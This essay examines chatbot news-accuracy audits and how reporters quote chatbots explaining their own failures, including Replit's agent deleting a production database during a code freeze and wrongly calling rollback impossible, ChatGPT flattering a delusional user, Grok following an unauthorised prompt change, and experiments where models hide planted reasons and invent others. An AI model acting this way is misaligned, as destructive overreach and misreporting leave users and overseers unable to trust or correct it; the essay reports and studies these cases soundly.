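The Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Gemini how the recent Los Angeles fires had started. Gemini began well by writing that investigators hadn't identified what ignited every fire. It then described climate change as a major contributor to the conditions and attributed this explanation to CBC News, though none of its five links led to CBC. The graders marked it down for false attribution, but this part of the answer also strayed from the question, since dry conditions help explain why fires spread rather than how they start. One of the links led to a PBS report about a California utility that thought its equipment might have started one of the fires, which comes much closer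 to an answer.

In a third case, a chatbot gave a sound reason but invented some of the evidence for it. The BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Perplexity named pay cuts of up to £8,000, and the BBC article it cited did quote the union leader Sharon Graham complaining of "savage pay cuts". But Perplexity presented a reworded version of Graham's sentence as a direct quotation. It also attributed quotations to the union and the city council that the graders could not find anywhere.

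The chatbots also gave false causes in answers to other kinds of question. When the German broadcaster ZDF asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Copilot misleadingly implied that the dispute over the gesture had caused Musk to resign as Trump's adviser. Gemini told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". The White House had imposed the tariffs to punish the two countries for not stopping fentanyl trafficking, so Gemini's answer presented the reason for the tariffs as a description of the taxed goods.

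### How much weight the 45% can bear

The graders worked for organisations with a stake in the result. They were judging how chatbots treated their own employers' reporting, and the EBU was pressing regulators to enforce existing laws against AI companies. Hiding the chatbots' names kept graders from favouring one over another, but not from judging all four too harshly. Project teams rechecked every problem that a grader had called significant. They describe no similar recheck of answers that graders had passed, so any errors the graders missed would have stayed in the data.

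The share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26% at one organisation to 67% at another. Differences in language, the amount of local news online and the strictness of the graders could all have contributed to this gap. The graders didn't assess short answers written by journalists, so we can't tell how many of those would also have had significant problems.

The BBC's own results suggest that chatbots were improving. It found significant issues in 51% of answers in its first round and 37% in the second. The real improvement may have been larger, because the first round used paid versions of three of the four chatbots and the second used free ones. The samples were fairly small, though, at 362 and 237 answers.

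The EBU (2025) wrote in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It does not appear to have repeated the research in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covered an EBU event in Geneva, still quoted the October 2025 figures in July.

### Same-day news with five options

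In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on much fresher news. Each day from February 9 to 22, 2026, they collected the top articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They had Gemini 3 Flash write 25 multiple-choice questions a day for each service, 2,100 in all. Every chatbot answered every question with web search available.

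Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, with 95.6% of its answers correct. Grok 4 followed with 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro with 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet with 90.4% and GPT-5 with 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. All six did worst in Hindi, where they averaged 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages.

The questions were typically about a figure, a name, a date or a place, but at least one was about a cause. The chatbots had to identify what had forced NASA to cut short a fuelling rehearsal for its Artemis II moon mission. Claude searched, found a NASA blog post about the test, and correctly chose a hydrogen leak over four other options, including a helium problem and bad weather. At least one other leading chatbot got this wrong. Claude's explanation was fully grounded because NASA, which had stopped the test, had published the reason and Claude had read it.

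Users seldom get five options to choose from, so on April 6 Suzgun and colleagues asked one day's questions both with and without the options. Across 850 matched pairs of answers, accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to between 70% and 71% without them. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points, Grok 4 about 13, GPT-5 about 15 and GPT-4o mini about 22. The chatbots ranked in the same order of accuracy both ways.

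Three language models marked the free-form answers, under instructions to count replies such as "I could not find..." as wrong. The roughly 29% of answers marked wrong therefore include both confident falsehoods and abstentions, which Suzgun and colleagues don't report separately. An abstention does much less harm than a confident falsehood to someone who wants to know why an event happened.

### What search adds

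Suzgun and colleagues switched off search for the English questions to measure how much the chatbots depended on it. Accuracy fell by 31 percentage points for GPT-5, 46 for Grok 4, and amounts in between for the others. Grok went from about one wrong answer in each day's 25 questions to about twelve.

Even so, the chatbots answered 51% to 61% of the questions correctly, while random guessing would have scored 20%. Their training data ended before the events in the news, but some questions asked for background they could have learned earlier, and on others they could work out which option was most plausible. Some of the correct answers must therefore have been lucky or well-informed guesses.

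The audit is a weaker test of whether chatbots search when they need to, because each question opened with a line such as "Today is February 10, 2026". That line made the need to search as obvious as in most of the Tom's Guide prompts about Iran.

With search on, the six chatbots made 1,497 errors. Suzgun and colleagues attribute 71.5% of them to retrieval problems, with 38.8% from searches that found nothing useful and 32.7% from searches that found a page on the right subject with different details. In only 3.3% of the errors, the chatbot found the right source but misread it.

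Some errors of the second kind are disagreements between sources. When GPT-5 was asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, it answered 10% and cited a website. The answer was based on what GPT-5 had found, but it counted as wrong because the BBC's Hindi article had put the share at 7%.

Gemini 3 Pro made a more troubling error when asked about a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The question was when a town councillor had learned that his wife was safe. Gemini found that the shooting began at 13:20 and that the lockdown lasted more than two hours, and concluded that he heard at about 15:30. He heard nothing until after 17:00. Gemini had sources for the lockdown but not for what the councillor knew. A chatbot can construct a false cause in the same way, by inferring from accurate facts what probably happened next.

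The 71.5% figure is less certain than it looks. Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to decide why each answer had gone wrong. All three agreed on 54.5% of the errors, but in 141 cases each picked a different cause and a preset ranking decided which one to use. The models were explaining other models' mistakes after the fact, and nobody outside the companies could inspect the search systems. Switching search off provides firmer evidence because the researchers changed one thing and measured the effect. This test shows that the chatbots need search, but not how many of their remaining errors come from poor search results.

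### Questions with one false detail

Suzgun and colleagues also tested how chatbots handle questions with false premises. They took English questions from four days and had Gemini 3 Flash alter one detail in each, such as the person involved, the timing or the source of a figure. They added a sixth option, similar to "None of the above", and asked each of four chatbots 100 altered questions.

One question was about the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, who had just died. The altered version contained the statement "Jesse Jackson Jr. has passed away at the age of 84", followed by the question "What was his birth name?" Jesse Jackson Jr. is Jackson's son and was alive. GPT-5 replied, "The birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr. is Jesse Louis Jackson Jr.," and chose "Jesse Louis Jackson" instead of the correct option, "None of the above".

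GPT-5's sentence about the son's name is true, and the Wikipedia page it cited supports it, but the answer left out that the son hadn't died. A user who had confused the two men would have received a correct name and a link, but would still have believed that the son was dead.

The four chatbots had scored between 88% and 96% on the unaltered questions from those days. On the altered ones, they did much worse:

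| Chatbot | Pointed out the false detail | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Random guessing would have scored about 17%, so GPT-5 did barely better than chance. Suzgun and colleagues also write that GPT-5 accepted false premises 64% of the time, which means only that it failed to point out the false detail in that share of questions. Grok accepted 41% by the same measure, although it chose the right answer more often than any other chatbot.

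Gemini 3 Pro noticed false details most often but came second on right answers, because noticing a mistake and choosing the right option are separate steps. Each chatbot answered 100 questions, so we can use the table to work out the minimum number of times each did one without the other. Claude must have pointed out the false detail but still chosen a wrong option at least 32 times, and Gemini at least 25 times. Grok must have chosen the right option without mentioning the false detail at least 11 times. Suzgun and colleagues think Grok's searches often turned up the true facts, which it then used without mentioning the error in the question.

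The marking may have widened the difference. In one altered question, the user asked for the Heritage Foundation's estimate of how much of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, the White House had carried out. The BBC had reported an estimate of 53%, but it came from the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that explained the mix-up and then chose 53% would have served the user well but been marked wrong. Suzgun and colleagues define a right answer in one place as either rejecting the premise or recovering the true facts, but in another as abstaining.

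In an ordinary conversation, the first column of the table probably matters more than the second, because a user who learns that the question contains a mistake can correct it and ask again. Grok tends to work around the mistake without mentioning it, which produces good scores but leaves the user misinformed.

These results are relevant to "why" questions, which always assume that an event happened, but they are the least certain in the audit. The researchers used 100 English questions that a language model had designed to mislead, and they describe the sharp drop in accuracy as suggestive, not a measure of everyday performance.

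### How 45% and 95% fit together

The broadcasters graded whole answers, in which a chatbot might make a dozen claims and cite several sources. The Stanford-led team mostly marked a single choice. Suppose that a chatbot gets each claim right 95% of the time, and that errors in different claims are independent. An answer with five claims is then free of errors 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time, and an answer with ten claims 60% of the time. The same chatbot could do very well in one audit and poorly in the other. (The broadcasters' 45% leaves out minor errors, which narrows the difference somewhat.)

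The 45% also includes problems that the Stanford-led team did not mark, such as missing links and poor context. On accuracy alone, the results are much closer. The broadcasters found significant inaccuracies in 20% of answers. In the Stanford-led audit, the six chatbots answered wrongly an average of 12% of the time when given answer options and about 29% without them. But the broadcasters excluded refusals from their results, while the Stanford-led team counted replies without an answer as wrong.

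The chatbots had also changed in the eight months between the tests. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o when the broadcasters questioned it, and the later audit included GPT-5. Better access to sources probably doesn't explain the higher scores in 2026, because the broadcasters had opened their websites to the chatbots, whereas in the later audit Claude never cited the BBC and GPT-5 almost never did.

Neither audit separated causal explanations from other answers, so neither gives an error rate for them. The broadcasters graded answers to several "why" questions but didn't record separately whether the stated cause was right. Suzgun and colleagues included occasional causal questions among questions about dates and numbers. In both audits, news organisations had already published material that the chatbots could use to answer. They had published no such material about Cathy Vogan's suspension or the camera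 seller's account, so there is no reason to expect the same accuracy in those cases.

The broadcasters saved the answers and the links, so someone could work out how often chatbots give false or unsupported causes for public events. That person would have to pick out every cause a chatbot named, check whether it was true, and check separately whether the linked page gave it.

### Newer tests

AI companies have since replaced the models in both audits. In May 2026, Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published a study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Forum AI's researchers asked more than 3,100 questions about subjects including politics, healthcare and foreign affairs. On elections, 90% of the answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Like the broadcasters' 45%, this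 figure combines different faults. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so more than half of all election answers failed only on bias or choice of sources, which depend more on the evaluator's judgment. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) notes that the chatbots often stated the faulty information confidently.

The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) treats the study as evidence that chatbots had not improved since a test more than a year earlier, but the two tests were different, so comparing them can't establish this. The article also cites a series of tests by the ratings company NewsGuard that does allow comparison over time. NewsGuard bases its prompts on false stories already in circulation. The ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of their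 answers in August 2024 and in 35% a year later.

Over the same year, as the EBU and BBC point out, the share of NewsGuard's prompts that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. This accounts for part of the increase in repeated false claims. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69 of every 100 prompts and repeated a false claim in 18, or 26% of those they answered. If they had answered every prompt just as reliably, the overall rate would have risen from 18% to 26%. It rose to 35%, perhaps because the prompts they used to decline were harder, or because they had become less reliable on the rest.

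NewsGuard links the disappearance of non-answers to the spread of web search in chatbots. Suzgun and colleagues found that search greatly improved accuracy, but they asked about events that the BBC had reported, so a search could find reliable accounts. When a false story dominates the results, as theories about Gaza probably did after Grok's suspension, a chatbot that searches can repeat it.

The newest comparable test is by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, which had published its first results by October 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on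 civic questions.

Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims associated with the most sensitive questions. But some gave outdated information as current, and several presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, and one failed to give a coherent answer. States United's *AI and Elections*, a test of ChatGPT and Google's AI before the 2026 midterms, similarly found that accuracy was improving but that answers to voters' questions were incomplete and inconsistent.

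Full Fact asks each chatbot the same 22 questions every day, so it can catch one that is wrong one day and right the next. A reporter who asks only once could conclude that the chatbot always gets the question wrong, or always gets it right. Over ten weeks, Full Fact collects about 1,500 answers from each chatbot. Because these cover only 22 questions, they are much better evidence of how consistent chatbots are than of how often they get the news wrong.

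## Newspapers quote chatbots on the chatbots' own failures

When a chatbot's failure has made the news, reporters have sometimes asked the chatbot to explain it. The chatbot replies immediately and in the first person, while the company behind it may take a day to comment or never comment at all. Between May 2025 and January 2026, news organisations published chatbots' explanations of four serious failures. In each case, other evidence confirmed or contradicted part of the explanation.

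### Grok's South Africa replies, May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok began adding passages about "white genocide" in South Africa to its replies on X about unrelated subjects. A user who asked how many times HBO had changed its name got the number and then a paragraph about farm attacks. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had promoted the unfounded claim of a white genocide there for months. The off-topic replies stopped within hours.

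The Fortune article *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) printed Grok's long reply to a request to explain itself, but not the exact wording of the request. Grok wrote that an instruction to accept the genocide claim as real had overridden its usual attention to relevance. The headline repeated Grok's claim about who gave the instruction.

Other reporters got different explanations. CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025) describes asking on Wednesday, "Did someone program Grok to discuss 'white genocide' specifically?" Grok replied that it appeared so, and that the likely source was "Elon Musk's influence". On Thursday morning it told CNBC, "No, I wasn't programmed" to do this. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) printed a technical account, in which a round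 of further training had given the topic too much weight and xAI had fixed the fault by "rebalancing embeddings", the numbers that represent words inside a model. The Present Age (2025), a newsletter by the media critic Parker Molloy, reproduces a later reply in which Grok denied the instruction and blamed its training data. Grok cited two news articles in support, one of which, judging by its web address, reported the instruction Grok was denying.

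Late on Thursday, xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" made to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The change had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". The reply to Fortune was therefore much closer to the company's account than the reply to Mediaite, although the latter had more technical detail.

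The individual claims in the Fortune reply differ in what Grok could have known:

| Claim in Grok's reply | Could Grok have had evidence? | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction told it to accept the genocide claim | Yes, while the instruction was in its context | xAI confirmed a prompt change but gave no wording |
| The instruction came from "my creators at xAI" | Not unless the prompt named its author | xAI blamed an unauthorised change and named nobody |
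| The instruction caused the off-topic replies | Not directly, because the context doesn't record how a model computes a reply | Researchers got similar replies by adding such an instruction |
| Its design is to be sceptical | Yes, if the prompt described it that way | Prompts that xAI published later call Grok "extremely skeptical" |
| xAI had fixed the fault | Only from posts, articles or a notice in its context | The off-topic replies had stopped |

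Even the first claim may not have been a report of Grok's instructions. Grok told Fortune that it had already "been adjusted", and if xAI had removed the instruction by then, Grok could no longer read it. It could have found the theory in posts and articles about a changed prompt, which were widespread by Thursday. Its answer to CNBC the day before had openly relied on users' posts and news reports. A reply based on good reporting can be grounded, but a newspaper that prints it as the chatbot's confession is repeating other people's reporting.

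Grok's statements during the fault are better evidence. Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* quotes a post in which Grok wrote, unprompted, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real". The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to print what it called its verbatim prompt, which included an order to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated", but she warned that Grok might have made the text up. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, thought Grok had pieced the wording together from available evidence. He suspected the real instruction had gone to a separate system, which searched X and the web and passed Grok a hidden "Post Analysis".

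None of this could establish Musk's involvement, although Landymore called Grok's answers the closest anyone would get to a "smoking gun". Grok inferred Musk's influence from his public statements, which any reader could have done. After xAI's statement, VentureBeat still couldn't tell whether the change was a political stunt, a disgruntled employee's protest or a failed experiment.

### What a system prompt can prove

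An incident three months earlier shows the difference between reporting an instruction and explaining it. In February 2025, X users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin of xAI confirmed the instruction, said the company had reverted it, and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. Users could read the instruction themselves, but they had to take xAI's word for who had added it.

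After the South Africa incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts, and it lists a public collection of them on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The Verge's article *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* quotes an instruction in them to be "extremely skeptical", which fits Grok's description of itself in Fortune. But xAI published these prompts after removing the unauthorised change, so they can't show what the altered version contained.

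A test can help when the text of the system prompt is missing. Talking Points Memo's *Grok’s ‘White Genocide’ Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized* reports that independent researchers prefaced ordinary prompts with an instruction to treat the genocide claims as true and got replies similar to Grok's. This shows that such an instruction can produce the fault, but it doesn't prove that xAI's prompt contained the same words or rule out Fraser's theory about a second system.

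Reporters could use published prompts to explain Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) explained the posts by citing an instruction that xAI had added to the system prompt and then removed, rather than by asking Grok. Willison also looked at the prompt, and his best guess at the cause was a line telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Two days later, in a statement on the @grok account, xAI blamed other lines, at least one of them missing from the published prompts. The company had found them through "multiple ablations and experiments", which means removing parts of the prompt to see whether the behaviour changes.

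The published prompt was evidence of what xAI had told Grok, but it only partly explained why Grok misbehaved. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that any prompt could be the whole explanation, since similar prompt changes don't make other models produce Nazi rhetoric.

Reporters can also ask a chatbot to print its prompt, but they need to check that it didn't invent the text or find it online. In July 2025 a user appeared to extract the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, but Willison pointed out that the model might have searched the web and found the prompt for ordinary Grok 4. A reporter should ask in several new conversations with search off. If the same long passage comes back each time, it is probably in the context, since invented wording would usually vary.

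### Replit's agent and the rollback, July 2025

Replit is a platform where an AI agent writes and runs software from instructions in plain English. On the ninth day of a project there, the agent told the investor Jason Lemkin that his database appeared empty. PC Gamer (2025) reports that the agent first wrote only that "something happened" to clear the data. When Lemkin then asked whether it had "deleted our entire database without permission" during a freeze meant to prevent any changes, the agent answered yes and repeated most of his question.

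heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* quotes a fuller answer. The agent wrote that it had run a command, "npm run db:push", because it "panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". A command appears in the agent's own transcript and in Replit's logs, so the agent could truthfully report it and the company could check. No log records panic. The sentence also puts the empty-looking database before the command, so it doesn't make clear whether the command had emptied the database or the agent had run it in response to some earlier fault.

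News coverage gave the agent's claim that it panicked as much prominence as the command it ran. Fortune (2025) listed the panic among the things the agent "admitted". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* put it in a subheading, and also reported that the agent, when asked, rated its own conduct 95 out of 100 on a data catastrophe scale. One reader commented that a model asked for its reasoning will produce an excuse common enough in its training text to seem plausible. This explains the word "panicked" better than anything in the articles, though nobody tested it.

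Lemkin also asked whether he could roll the database back to an earlier version. In posts that LatestLY (2025) reproduces, he wrote that the agent had called this impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version. He then reported, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

Replit's documentation would have given Lemkin a reason to doubt the agent, but not a certain answer. The Stack (2025) quotes the documentation, which states that a rollback includes "any database changes" and then refers to the user's "entire development environment". Lemkin had lost live production data, so a careful reader might still have wondered whether a rollback would restore it. Running the rollback settled the question. Asking the agent again would only have produced another statement from a model that had either no evidence for its first one or had misread it.

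Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. According to NDTV (2025), Masad also said that Replit had backups that users could restore with one click, and promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". Even with access to the company's records, he thought the cause needed investigating.

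### ChatGPT's report to a user's mother, July 2025

On July 20, two days after Lemkin's posts, The Wall Street Journal published *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025). Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old man from Wisconsin, had come to believe he had discovered how to travel faster than light, and ChatGPT had encouraged him. In May he went to hospital with a severe manic episode. His mother, Dawn Gajdosik, found hundreds of pages of flattery in his chat log and typed, "please self-report what went wrong."

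ChatGPT replied that it had "failed to interrupt what could resemble a manic or dissociative episode" and had "blurred the line between imaginative role-play and reality". The log contained plenty of clues to Gajdosik's son's condition, although the answer looked perceptive because she hadn't mentioned it. Irwin had asked whether he was unwell. When he wrote that his mother thought he was acting crazy, ChatGPT replied: "She thought you were spiraling. You were ascending." ChatGPT could read all this if Gajdosik typed her question in the same conversation.

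ChatGPT could therefore base its summary on the mistakes visible in the conversation, much as another reader could. Her question already implied that something had gone wrong. The Journal's reporter checked the summary by reviewing Irwin's full exchanges from May 1 onwards. Those exchanges are much stronger evidence than the summary and would have supported the article without it.

The log doesn't contain the reason ChatGPT flattered Irwin. ChatGPT wrote that it had not upheld its "higher duty to stabilize, protect and gently guide" him, describing the failure as a lapse of conscience. OpenAI's staff had more relevant information. In April the company had announced that it was rolling back an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too flattering. Andrea Vallone, a research lead on OpenAI's safety team, told the Journal that such conversations were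 rare and therefore unfamiliar to the model. Neither statement fully explains Irwin's conversations, which took place after the rollback, but both concern how OpenAI built the product.

ChatGPT also couldn't establish the headline's claim that it had made Irwin's illness worse. The best evidence comes from people who knew or examined him. Irwin said he would have gone to his mother for help if the chatbot had confirmed his fears. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in his lawsuit against OpenAI, quotes a psychiatrist's diagnosis of a brief psychotic disorder "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". It also reports that he sent ChatGPT 1,460 messages in 48 hours. The complaint presents one side, but a court can examine the medical records and the message log.

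The Present Age's *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* criticises the Journal for a push notification about "a stunning moment of self reflection". Molloy argues that this obscured the real story, including a former OpenAI adviser's statement that the company had traded safety off against releasing new models. The criticism of the notification is fair, but the Journal had obtained that statement itself and had also questioned OpenAI, so it did not use the chatbot's answer in place of the company's. The Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions* lists the newspaper's work on the subject as a finalist for technology reporting.

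### Grok's apology, written to order, January 2026

At the end of December 2025, X users were using Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. After Grok produced one such image of two young girls, a user asked it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Grok wrote that it deeply regretted the incident, attributed it to "a failure in safeguards", and added, "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues."

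Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) compares this apology with Grok's reply to another user, who had asked for "a defiant non-apology". Grok wrote that some people had got upset over "just pixels", that xAI was "not babysitting sensitivities", and that they should "deal with it". Grok acknowledged making the image in both replies, but the regret and the contempt came from the users' requests. A reporter who saw only the defiant reply might have written that xAI was unrepentant, with as much justification as those who reported an apology.

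Most of the headlines used the first. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* lists Newsweek's "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes" and a Reuters headline in which "Grok says" that lapses in safeguards led to the images. CNBC reported Grok's claim that it was "urgently fixing" the problem. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* (2026) called the text "a formal apology" and dated it to December 28, which was the date of the image. The post the article reproduced was from January 1.

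Reporters could compare the promised fixes with what X and xAI were doing. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI answered its questions with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies", and that X posted a general statement saying it removes illegal content and suspends the accounts responsible. On January 6, WIRED counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or states of undress that Grok published in under five minutes. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between December 31 and January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

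X restricted image generation to paying users on January 8. Later that month it announced that it would stop anyone from prompting Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Lawfare contrasts the January 8 restriction with taking the model offline until the company had fixed it. Techdirt wrote on January 7 that there was no evidence of any change under way. The restriction came the next day, so somebody may have been working on it when Grok wrote its apology. But unless xAI had put that information in Grok's context or posted it where Grok could find it, Grok had no basis for the claim.

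### Who answers for the failure

Molloy argues that headlines such as "Grok apologizes" let a company avoid answering for its product. The January coverage supports this well. xAI had given reporters only an insult, yet news outlets reported an apology and said that repairs were under way. Molloy suggests that the insult should have been the headline.

News outlets also make the opposite mistake and present a company's statements as its chatbot's. When xAI apologised from the @grok account in July 2025, NBC News attributed the apology to the chatbot. Platformer warned readers not to trust Grok's account of its own prompt, but later in the same article it credited Grok with xAI's promises to publish prompts and hire a monitoring team. Readers can hold only the company to those promises.

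Quoting a chatbot doesn't always take pressure off its maker. In May, Nolan and Smith used Grok's reply to ask xAI who had the authority to give such an instruction. The company, which had ignored reporters for more than a day, published its statement that night. The quotation gave reporters a precise question, though it may not have prompted the statement, since the off-topic replies had already embarrassed the company.

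A chatbot's output is also news in its own right. Customers deciding whether to use Replit should know that its agent told a man his data was gone when he could still recover it. Techdirt says that no language model ever admits to anything, and it quotes both of Grok's letters in full because together they are its best evidence for that claim. Newspapers therefore have a good reason to print such text as a product's output, along with the request that produced it, but this doesn't justify using the text as a source on what happened inside the company.

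Some newsrooms have started to do this. Techdirt notes that Reuters changed its January headline and added reporting. DeepLearning.AI's *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* attributes the explanation of the May incident to xAI in its headline and first sentence. But the older practice continued. Four days after the South Africa replies, The Guardian's *Musk’s AI bot Grok blames ‘programming error’ for its Holocaust denial* (2025) again put the chatbot's explanation in the headline, and that August several outlets repeated Grok's guess about its suspension.

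Molloy's advice to journalists is to name the company instead of the chatbot, avoid verbs such as "thinks" and "refuses", and include a sentence explaining that a generated apology isn't introspection. This would have improved most of the January headlines, but that sentence doesn't tell readers which factual claims to believe. For that, a reporter has to print the question, say whether the chatbot could have had evidence for its answer, and report what the company said or what a test found. An account of Grok's apology could have read:

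A user asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note". The generated note included a statement that xAI was reviewing its safeguards. xAI has not confirmed this, and it answered questions with the automatic message "Legacy Media Lies". Grok was still producing sexualised images of women on Tuesday.

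## Experiments in which the true cause of a model's answer is known

Nobody could check whether Replit's agent had really "panicked" before it ran its command. Researchers can avoid this problem by supplying the cause themselves. They ask a model the same question many times, with and without one addition, such as a sentence in the prompt. If the answers differ between the two versions, the addition caused the difference. The researchers then ask the model why it answered as it did and compare its explanation with what they added.

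### A planted reason to leave out Einstein

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted causes in reasoning traces, the working notes that many recent models write before they answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and a large and a small version of Qwen3, whose traces outsiders can read and edit. The 50 questions asked for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century or the five most famous beverage companies. When nothing was planted, more than 99% of the answers included one particular item for each question, such as Albert Einstein or Coca-Cola.

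The researchers then wrote the opening of the trace themselves and let the model continue it. In the extreme version, the reason for excluding Einstein was that he was human and "I HATE HUMAN". In the plausible version, it was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. For Coca-Cola, the extreme reason was that a human had founded the company, and the plausible one was that people linked its marketing to unhealthy sugar consumption. Afterwards the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein or Coca-Cola.

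| Model | Planted reason | Lists that still included the item | Explanations that disclosed the planted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The models typically invented a reason instead of disclosing the planted one. One explanation for Einstein's absence was that the list favoured scientists who did most of their work in the 20th century. This would not exclude Einstein, who published special relativity in 1905 and general relativity a decade later. Another explanation was that he overshadowed other scientists who deserved a mention.

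A few replies did give the true cause. One described a "highly unprofessional, emotionally charged instruction" in the model's private notes, which suggests the planted text was still in the context when the researchers asked their question. If so, the models that gave other reasons also had the evidence in their context, and their false explanations weren't confabulations.

Qwen3-235B dropped the item about equally often under both versions but disclosed the plausible reason four times as often. Training probably makes it less likely to repeat hateful text. Hao and colleagues also found that internal patterns associated with flattery and deception were strongly active while the models wrote their false explanations. This correlation doesn't show that the models intended to deceive.

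The low disclosure rates for plausible reasons are less reliable than those for extreme ones. The researchers appear to have asked their follow-up question after all 30,000 altered traces, including those after which the model had listed the item anyway. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 43.6% of the plausible cases, and in those cases the question "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" had a false premise. If every disclosure came from the other 56.4%, the disclosure rate among real omissions was 63% (35.3 / 56.4) rather than 35.3%. The same correction raises the rate for extreme reasons only from 5.1% to 6.9%.

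The planted text also combined a reason with an order to leave the item out. Qwen3-235B obeyed equally well whichever reason came with the order, so the order may have caused the omission more than the reason did. If so, an accurate explanation would be "my notes told me to avoid Einstein", with no mention of hating humans. The researchers might have marked that answer as a failure, because they counted an explanation as disclosure only if it restated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own.

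Embarrassment can't explain a milder experiment. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave small open models multiple-choice questions with an extra sentence, which reported that "a domain expert" had concluded that the answer was X. The option X was always wrong. The effect of the sentence is

P(answer = X | sentence) − P(answer = X | no sentence)

The second term removes the cases in which a model would have picked X anyway, which happened about 22% of the time. Across 2,116 questions, the effect was between 64 and 68 percentage points in the three main models. One model's rate of choosing the wrong option rose from about 22% to about 90%.

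When asked to explain the choice, three of the four models tested attributed it to the expert in no more than 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. The prompt mentioned the expert, and trusting an expert is nothing to hide. But the question, "Why did you choose (X)? Because", invites an argument for X, so some of these models may have been defending the option rather than describing how they chose it.

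### Self-criticism after a wrong guess

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) examines what models write after being told they were wrong. Three students had answered an exam question by hand: "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The 17-year-old wrote formally and hedged, while the 45-year-old wrote about season tickets for ice hockey. Six models had to match the three answers to the writers' ages and genders. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the model what had led it to its guesses.

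| Model | Correct matches, no background given | Average confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

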